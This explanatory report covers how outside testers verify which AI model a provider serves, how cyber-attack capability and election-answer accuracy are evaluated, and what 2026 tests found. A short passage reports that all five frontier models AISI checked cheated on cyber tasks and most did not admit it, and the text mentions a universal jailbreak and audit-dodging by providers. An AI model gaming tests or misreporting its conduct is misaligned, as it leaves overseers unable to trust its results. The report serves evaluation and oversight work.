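The simplest remedy is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the string completely. A laboratory that records the hash of the weights it tested can later confirm with practical certainty whether a file is the same one, with little more work than reading it. But a chatbot's users never see the file, so a developer could keep the tested weights on one machine, show their hash on request, and serve the public a different model from another.

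A hash can verify only the files it was computed from. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so their weight files would have the same hash, although only Fable has the strong safeguards. A useful record would therefore also include hashes of the system prompt, the safety classifiers and the rules for sending requests to other models.

Statistical tests look at the answers instead. The method in TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) requires the weights of the claimed model. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the interface and measures how surprising the claimed model would find each answer. At each token *t*, the surprise *s*ₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually appeared. The auditor subtracts the surprise to be expected at that point, *H*ₜ, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation:

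*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *σ*ₜ² is the variance of the surprise at token *t*. An answer that the claimed model wrote should usually score near zero. But honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor first finds the randomness setting that best centres the batch's scores, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some of the batch.

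An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs these models. Across 26 endpoints that served the model they advertised, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the test never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. A laboratory would worry about this kind of swap.

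Other tests that use only text do worse. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell original models from quantised ones by their writing, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers also warn that a provider can recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model without access to its weights, by comparing an interface's current outputs with its earlier ones. They send it the single letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers randomly regroup the old and new readings many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap. On 290 altered versions of five small models,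 the method scored 0.915 overall, which is roughly the probability that an altered version looks more changed than an unaltered one (guessing would score 0.5). At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the four providers whose responses they report confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and it works only where the interface reveals probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace did. Anthropic's interface did not in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. The method costs very little to run, but someone still has to investigate each change it flags.

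### Hardware that attests what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed-off part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which program and files it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect a test to the product that people later use:

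1. The developer loads the encrypted model into a TEE, and the tester loads the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's files, which would also settle the conflict over private questions.
2. The TEE runs the test. The chip signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score, and the record goes into a public log.
3. When a customer sends a request, a TEE loads the model, checks its hash against the log, and returns the answer with a signed record of its own.

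Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU without a TEE. Newer GPUs have secure modes with far less overhead. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% on an Nvidia H100 handling 64 requests at once. Users may notice the longer delays more, which *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) puts at about 21% to 30% above normal. On the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so the lower figure may be closer to a best case than a typical one.

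If the chip is secure, attestation has a negligible error rate because the hash either matches or it doesn't. However, *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, both disclosed in 2025, that extract secrets from a TEE through a device installed in the machine. Guarded data centres offer some protection because outsiders can't easily reach the hardware, but they offer less when the company under examination runs the data centre.

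### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, similar to a sealed hash, and attaches a mathematical proof to each answer showing that the committed model produced it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to compute a proof. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If every token needs its own pass, proving a 2,000-token answer takes more than 18 days. *Sable* (2026) gives a much lower figure for zkLLM, 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, or about 13 minutes for the same answer. The figures seem to differ because the first assumes that tokens are proved one by one and the second that they are proved all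 together.

Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter for each token on a model with 32 billion parameters, partly because it ran on a faster chip. FlashProve, another system from 2026, needs 0.56. At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 tokens would take roughly 56 seconds for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A laboratory could manage that for spot checks, but proving every customer's conversation would be a heavy burden. Sable is also not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs don't guarantee that the weights stay secret.

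*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster method. Committing to a complete run of the model takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and reveals some of the weights.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, raises a different difficulty. FlashProve and its predecessors prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas commercial servers use rounded decimals. The two sometimes produce different answers, and then an honest developer can't prove what its model really wrote. Song's system instead checks random samples of the computation that the server actually performed. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is wrong, *k* random checks catch at least one error with probability

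1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ.

If half the computation is wrong, 20 checks will miss it only about once in a million times, but if 1% is wrong, they will miss it 82% of the time. Song therefore guarantees detection only when the share of wrong computation is above a threshold, which is one half by default, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and always pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. In trials, the system wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of honestly performed computation. However, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took seven and a half minutes on a GPU.

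The first version also leaves out separate safety classifiers, which would need commitments of their own. This is a serious gap for a product such as Fable, because proof that the right weights produced an answer wouldn't show that the safeguards were on. For now, a laboratory would probably do best to use hashes of the whole configuration, attested hardware where the developer offers it, and cheap monitoring of the public interface.

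### When a changed model needs a new test

A changed hash doesn't show whether the change is important. Chauvin and colleagues can sometimes detect a single step of extra training, and nobody would repeat months of testing for that. RUSI's authors, the Forum and OpenAI don't say when a changed model needs a new test. A workable rule might have four parts:

- The developer reports every change to the weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards or routing before release, with new hashes.
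- New training or new tools trigger short versions of all the tests. Other changes trigger all of the short tests except those for capability.
- The laboratory compares the scores with those of the last version it tested in full. If a score has moved by more than chance would explain, it repeats the full test.
- Every result expires after six months. If monitoring detects a change that the developer hasn't reported, the laboratory runs the short tests at once.

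Suppose a model refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in the full test and 970 after an update. The drop is about three times the sampling error, so the laboratory would test again in full. It has to compare each update with the last full test because a developer could otherwise make ten changes that are each too small to trigger a full test but add up to a large one. Results need an expiry date because testers' methods and budgets improve even when the model stays the same.

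Developers would object that they change their products constantly. One provider told Chauvin and colleagues that it does so regularly, and Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's safeguards repeatedly within months. If each adjustment had to wait for a test, an urgent fix for a jailbreak could arrive too late. The rule could let developers tighten safeguards immediately and have the laboratory test them afterwards. But developers would have to judge for themselves what counts as tightening, and a filter that stops one attack may let another through or block harmless questions.

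Short tests also use too few requests to catch rare failures. If the questions stay the same, developers may learn them and tune their models to pass. The laboratory would therefore have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

The six-month expiry date is a guess. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so the expiry date would rarely matter for the newest models. It would matter more for older models that remain in service, such as Opus 4.8, which still answers many of the requests that Fable's safeguards block.

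## Testing for cyberattack risk

A model's cyber capability is what it can do to computer systems when it tries. Cyber risk is the harm that people can expect because the model exists. It depends on capability, but also on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, what attackers could do anyway, and how fast defenders patch their systems (install fixes for known flaws). A rough way to combine these is to multiply them:

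extra successful attacks = attempts × share that safeguards fail to stop × added chance of success × share of targets still unpatched

The added chance is the attacker's chance of success with the model minus the chance without it. As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts on unpatched targets with a strong model. Its safeguards let 1% of attempts through, and it raises the chance of success from 2% to 42%, so it adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 4 successes. A much weaker model might raise the chance only to 7%, but if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, it adds 1,000 × 1 × 0.05 = 50 successes. If defenders patch nine in ten targets before the attackers arrive, the 50 falls to 5. Ranking models by capability can therefore put their risks in the wrong order.

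The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from spring 2026, did about equally well in AISI's cyber tests, but anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, while Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group. AISI also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Developers have even less control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI pointed out that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

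### How the tests work and how they wear out

A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has built harder tests since 2023 to keep up with improving models, moving from probing models in a chat window to capture-the-flag exercises and then to simulated attacks with many steps.

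Question sets measure only knowledge, and they saturate first.

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. This tests a practical skill, and a program can usually check the answer. AISI's narrow suite has 96 of these tasks, and the institute uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. Of those 70, it rates 18 as suitable for technical people who aren't security specialists and 8 as requiring ten or more years' experience. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute wanted something harder because CTFs are unrealistic, not very complex, and poor at representing defenders who monitor their systems.

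Other tests use flaws in real software. If a flaw is already known, the tester can check the model's work against the correct answer. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which means running any program on the target. Information about known flaws gets into training data over time, so a later model may already have been trained on part of the answer.

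Unknown flaws, or zero-days, can't leak in this way. But nobody knows how many exist, so the tester can't calculate what percentage a model found. Ten discoveries might be nearly all the flaws in a program or a small fraction of them. The results are also hard to compare over time, because vendors fix the flaws that earlier models found.

A cyber range is a practice network with many machines, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. Ranges test planning and persistence as well as particular skills. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside. There are no active defenders, and the model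 isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, whereas all the tests above measure a model working alone. The tester randomly gives some participants the model and the others only ordinary tools, sets everyone the same task, and compares success rates. This comes closest to measuring the "added chance" in the formula, but it takes a lot of people. If 20% succeed without the model and 40% with it, a trial needs about 80 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model raises success only to 25%, the trial needs about 1,100 in each group.

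The choice of comparison group is also a problem. If its members can use last year's freely available models, the newest model may seem to add only five percentage points. After ten such models in a row, attackers would be 50 points better off, although no single trial had found a large effect. A tester could guard against this by keeping another group that uses no AI. Uplift trials also become less informative once a model can do the whole task alone, because they then mostly measure whether people let the model do it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide to this kind of evaluation, open for comment until 22 February 2027 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for advanced AI).

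### What outside testers found in 2026

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTFs in April 2026. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. AISI ran each task five times with up to 50 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. The table shows how several models did on that range with up to 100 million tokens per run.

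| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

With only ten runs, a model that succeeds in 3 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds in 6 could have a rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The later version's apparent improvement on this cyber range could therefore be luck. However, the later version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version never completed it. Both versions had the same name, which is one more reason to record exactly what was tested.

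In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI measures progress with time horizons. It estimates how long each task in its narrow suite would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

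The human comparison behind these figures is weaker than it may seem. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it admits understates what models can do. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Limiting the models is reasonable for following a trend, but a government can learn little from the results about what a well-funded attacker could do.

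The CAISI evaluations of named models that NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, then GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. American models appear mainly as comparisons, even though CAISI tests them under agreements with their developers. These publications are therefore more useful for judging how far Chinese models lag behind American ones than for checking an American developer's claim.

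UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of such testing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights later that month. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution on the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

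CAISI combines its results into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task 50% of the time would be expected to solve it 91% of the time if it gained 400 points. Most models' scores come from several benchmarks, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is larger. Because ExploitBench tests attacks on browsers, the score might also be quite misleading if Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at them.

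The two institutes roughly agree about GLM-5.2, which came out in June. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion on narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, but found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

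On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had solved its hardest range to date. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), checked the design.

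GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capability.

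Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate were below 78%, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. The result for GPT-6 Astra is a little harder to interpret because it counts only finished runs. It is reasonable to exclude runs that stopped because a server crashed, but runs that stopped because the model used up its budget should count as failures.

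The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer. Success rates on it no longer distinguish the two best models, though time and cost still do. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. This is an outside check on a developer's claim, but an easier one than usual, because the models' success settles the question, while failure would not have proved that they lacked the capability.

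*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI's update of 8 December, is more relevant to who can obtain such abilities. On three new ranges with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, though neither finished the hardest. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the gap was still about four months to the model's release and five to the publication of its weights.

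Cheating makes all such scores harder to interpret. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July AISI looked for cheating on cyber tasks in five frontier models and found it in all of them, and that most of the models did not admit to it when asked. In a mathematics test, the tainted answers should be thrown out, but this is less clear in a hacking test because real attackers also look for routes that the designers didn't intend. A tester probably has to report scores with and without the disputed successes, and explain how it decided which successes to count as disputed.

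### Why a score needs its number of attempts

Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 5% of runs. That sounds reassuring. But if an attacker can try *k* times, and each try has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 50, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A tester who runs the model ten times, as AISI usually does on The Last Ones, would see no successes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The tester could then truthfully report that the model failed every time, even though an attacker who made 50 attempts would probably succeed.

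Fifty tries need not cost much. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The expected cost of one success is the cost per run divided by the success rate. At $85 per run and a 30% success rate, a success would cost about $283. At $1.19 per run and a 5% success rate, it would cost about $24, so a cheap, unreliable model can be more useful to a criminal than a more reliable, expensive one. The 5% rate is hypothetical, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than that on the range.

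A 5% average can also result from very different patterns. On a test with 20 tasks, the model might have a 5% chance of solving each task, and fifty tries at each would then solve 18 or 19 of them. Or it might solve one task every time and the others never, so fifty tries at each would still solve only one. The tester needs to publish results for each task, or at least show how the number of solved tasks grows with repeated attempts.

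On a real network, a failed attempt can alert defenders, and tests on ranges without alarms can't measure how much this reduces an attacker's chance of success. If defenders notice one failed attempt in five and then lock the attacker out permanently, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 19% chance of being caught (0.95 × 0.2). Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or about 21%, instead of 92%.

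But defenders can't detect an attacker who looks for flaws in a copy of the software on a private computer. The attacker can fail there thousands of times and use only the attempt that worked. An attacker who doesn't care which company is breached can also try 50 companies once each, and would expect to break into two or three. The 92% figure is therefore about right for some kinds of attack and much too high for a persistent attack on one well-guarded network.

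A useful report would therefore state the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and whether failure had any penalty. By those standards, the 54.4% that Z.ai reported in August for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is hard to compare with the 24% that the institutes measured for GLM-5.2. The newer model may well be much better, but part of the difference could come from how each tester ran the benchmark.

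### Two hard cases for thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, but defenders need many of the same capabilities as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum says companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding how to handle cyber risk. For example, a model might find flaws in a bank's software equally well for the bank's security team and for a thief. A capability threshold would apply to that model, and the bank could object that the resulting restrictions stop it from fixing its own systems.

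Defenders do benefit. The AI Security Institute used frontier models to search its own cloud systems for mistakes in their configuration, and found and fixed some. The methods that took more human work gave the more conclusive results. The British government is also trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because tests in artificial environments show only so much, as DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains. (DSIT is AISI's parent department.)

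A model that is equally useful to both sides can still do harm. Suppose the bank's software has 20 flaws and the model finds 90% of them. The bank goes first and patches whatever it finds. If the model misses flaws at random each time, the thief has about an 85% chance of finding at least one that the bank missed (1 − 0.91²⁰). If the model always finds the same 18 flaws, the thief finds nothing new. The thief's real chance is probably somewhere in between, and no published capability score shows where. In either case, the bank benefits a lot from going first and patching quickly. If the thief goes first, or the bank takes a month to install its fixes, the thief has the advantage even though both have the same capability.

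The defender's objection is therefore a good argument about what should happen once a model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't justify moving the threshold or not measuring. Defenders could get the model earlier than the public and with fewer safeguards, which is roughly what Anthropic does with Mythos. They would then have some months to use it before open-weight models catch up, though sometimes much less. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's cyber abilities, while it tested and strengthened its controls. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, but many organisations will find that hard.

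Setting thresholds for building attacks rather than for finding flaws may also help. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. A threshold based on CyberGym would treat the two models alike, although Mythos 5 seems considerably more useful to an attacker. Building attacks also has defensive uses, since security teams do it to find out how serious a flaw is.

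A weaker model can also become dangerous when it gets better tools. Suppose a model fails all ten runs of a cyber range, so its developer places it below the threshold. Three months later somebody publishes a better harness, and the same model completes the range in four runs of ten. Its weights have not changed, so a rule that requires new tests only when the model changes would not trigger a retest.

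AISI's own tests leave room for such surprises. Its time horizons come from a simple harness with a low token limit, and it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the scores and how fast the frontier seems to advance. A threshold therefore has to specify the tools and the computing limit along with the score. For example, another laboratory could check whether "the model completes this range in at least three of ten runs, with 100 million tokens and the best harness available to us", whereas "the model can take over a company network" is too vague to test.

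Even a precise threshold needs a safety margin. If the serious danger begins at five successes in ten, the extra measures might have to start at one or two, because tools will improve before the next test. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards as tools improve, but someone who has published the weights can't. The margin for an open-weight model would therefore have to cover every tool that anyone builds afterwards, and nobody knows how to measure that. This seems to justify a lower threshold for open-weight models, even though researchers and businesses would lose some of the benefits of openness, such as running a model privately and adapting it.

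### What testers can publish

Readers need enough detail to judge a result, but attackers read the same reports. Most of the details needed to interpret a score are fairly safe to publish: the model and its settings, the number of runs, the budget, the human comparison and the stage at which the model got stuck. Criminals can't learn how to break into a system from these details. They may learn which model is worth using, but they can also find that out by trying a few models.

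Testers have good reason to withhold working attack programs, the wording of successful jailbreaks and details of unpatched flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system and mobile devices. Irregular describes the flaws only in general terms and is reporting them to the organisations concerned. This is the right choice, but readers can't yet check how serious the flaws are. Irregular could publish a hash of the full report now and the report itself after the vendors have fixed the flaws. Anyone could then check that the report hadn't changed in the meantime.

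Whether to publish a range's design is a harder choice. Publishing it in full would let other experts look for unrealistic features, but models might then learn the solution in training, which would spoil the test. A tester could publish a retired range while keeping its successor private. The US government classifies even the benchmark for identifying covered frontier models, so outsiders can't tell how close a given model is to the threshold. AISI was more open with Zero Energy, publishing a technical report along with the success rates, so outside experts can at least debate whether the range resembles a real company's network.

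## Testing the answers voters get

Most voters who use a frontier model use it as a chatbot. Its answers can be wrong about how, when or where to vote, or they can be politically slanted, treating one side better than the other without good reason. States or counties publish official answers to nearly all questions about voting procedure, so a tester can mark a chatbot's answers right or wrong. Testers often have no official answers to check for slant, since questions such as whether a tax cut is good policy are matters of opinion.

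A politically charged question can still have an official answer. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, asked five models whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas. Texas law forbids campaign clothing at the polls if the candidate is on the ballot. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that none of the models got this right.

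### Building a test of voting information

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, ran one of the most carefully documented tests before the November 2026 midterms. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen were ordinary voter questions, of which seven were the same in every state and eight were about local rules. Current and former election officials helped make them realistic. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines.

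Before grading the chatbots' answers to the ordinary questions, the researchers used official state and local websites to write a full reference answer to each one, including the deadlines, exceptions and pending changes a voter would need to know. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with the reference answers and flagged possible problems. Seven analysts then sorted the chatbots' answers into four classes: accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or otherwise inaccurate.

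These classes describe the type of mistake, which isn't quite the same as its severity. An "incomplete" answer that leaves out provisional ballots could lead a voter to leave without voting, while some "inaccurate" answers contained a false detail unrelated to the question. A tester could record the consequence separately, on a four-step scale: no effect, wasted time, a mistake the voter can still correct, and a lost vote. The scale might need another step for criminal offences, because some answers suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

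The wording of a question affects what the models tell voters. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained what happens without them. A test of only direct questions would have overstated how well the models inform voters, because a voter who has never heard of the rule can't ask about it.

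Answers were also worse in Spanish, with 55% accurate and complete compared with 71% in English, mostly because the Spanish answers left more out. For "Can I vote by mail?", the share was 42% in Spanish and 77% in English.

The test had two weaknesses that a laboratory could fix with more money. The researchers asked each question only once, so they could easily have missed mistakes that a chatbot makes only some of the time. They also reached five of the six models through the developer interface, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer product. Meta made the same objection in 2024, when it called the AI Democracy Projects' results for its model "meaningless". Such results do have meaning, because other companies build their products on the developer interface, but they are weak evidence about what voters see in the app.

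### What the tests found

The 2024 test is now mainly of historical interest. Teams drawn from more than 40 election officials and other experts graded 130 answers to 26 questions. Team majorities judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers judged inaccurate. Llama 2 told Californians that they could vote by text message, and all five models gave wrong instructions for registering to vote in Nevada.

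Several groups tested newer chatbots before the midterms. States United's *AI and Elections* covers ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). NPR reported the results, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them. Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county for the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*.

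| Test | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 402 answers on registration, dates, mail voting and candidates, mostly for three states | No factual errors, but many incomplete answers |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | 900 English answers to ordinary questions, ten states | 12% outdated or inaccurate, another 16% incomplete |
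| IFPG study in Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, two Google search products | Real voters' questions about voting logistics | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Schaul and Duncan, published October 2026 | Six, including ChatGPT, Claude, Alexa+ and Perplexity | More than 3,000 voter guides | 48% named no congressional district; 22% of the rest named the wrong one |

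The rise from no errors in February to 12% in June doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because the two studies ran different tests. States United asked basic questions, such as when the general election takes place, and at least 79 of the answers it received were bare lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly because the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they warn that their results don't estimate performance nationwide. In autumn 2025, States United had found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. The improvement by February is probably real, but its size is uncertain because States United changed the states and questions between the two rounds.

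The quality of answers differs a lot between products. In June, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 questions per model, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five to eight percentage points, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini could be equally good, but both were clearly ahead of the rest. In the IFPG study, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings that NPR reported.

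Some errors come from the websites that chatbots search. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, because it relied on a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner has since corrected the page. A tester who records the chatbot's sources can get such mistakes fixed quickly, although correcting one page may not prevent errors for other counties.

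### One wrong answer in a thousand

If chatbots answered a million election questions a day and got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give 1,000 wrong answers a day. That is far fewer than the 139,000 implied by the IFPG result at the same volume. The volume is a guess and may be too high. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 questions about politics a week, or about 93,000 a day, and only some of those would concern voting.

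It would also be hard to confirm that a chatbot's error rate was below one in 1,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need to find no errors in its answers to about 3,000 varied questions to show this with 95% confidence, and would need an official answer to each question.

In the IFPG study, about 42% of the wrong or outdated answers could mislead a voter (5.9 divided by 13.9). At that rate, 420 of the 1,000 wrong answers could do so. A misled voter loses their vote only if they act on the answer and discover the mistake too late. If one in ten acts on it and half of those find out in time, 21 people would lose their votes each day because of chatbots, or about 630 in the last 30 days before an election. The one-in-ten and one-half shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Losing 630 votes across a whole country would rarely change the result. But chatbots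 make more mistakes where rules have just changed, so many of the losses could fall in one state and might change the result of a close local race there.

The most dangerous errors are wrong dates. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have waited too long. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. A deadline that is too early can also keep people from voting, because those who think they have missed it may give up. In 2024 four of the five models left out Nevada's same-day registration and gave a registration deadline weeks before the election. The same mistake is much worse in the final week than in June, when the voter still has months to come across the right date. A test should therefore give extra weight to questions that people ask shortly before a deadline.

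### Expired answers and rules in court

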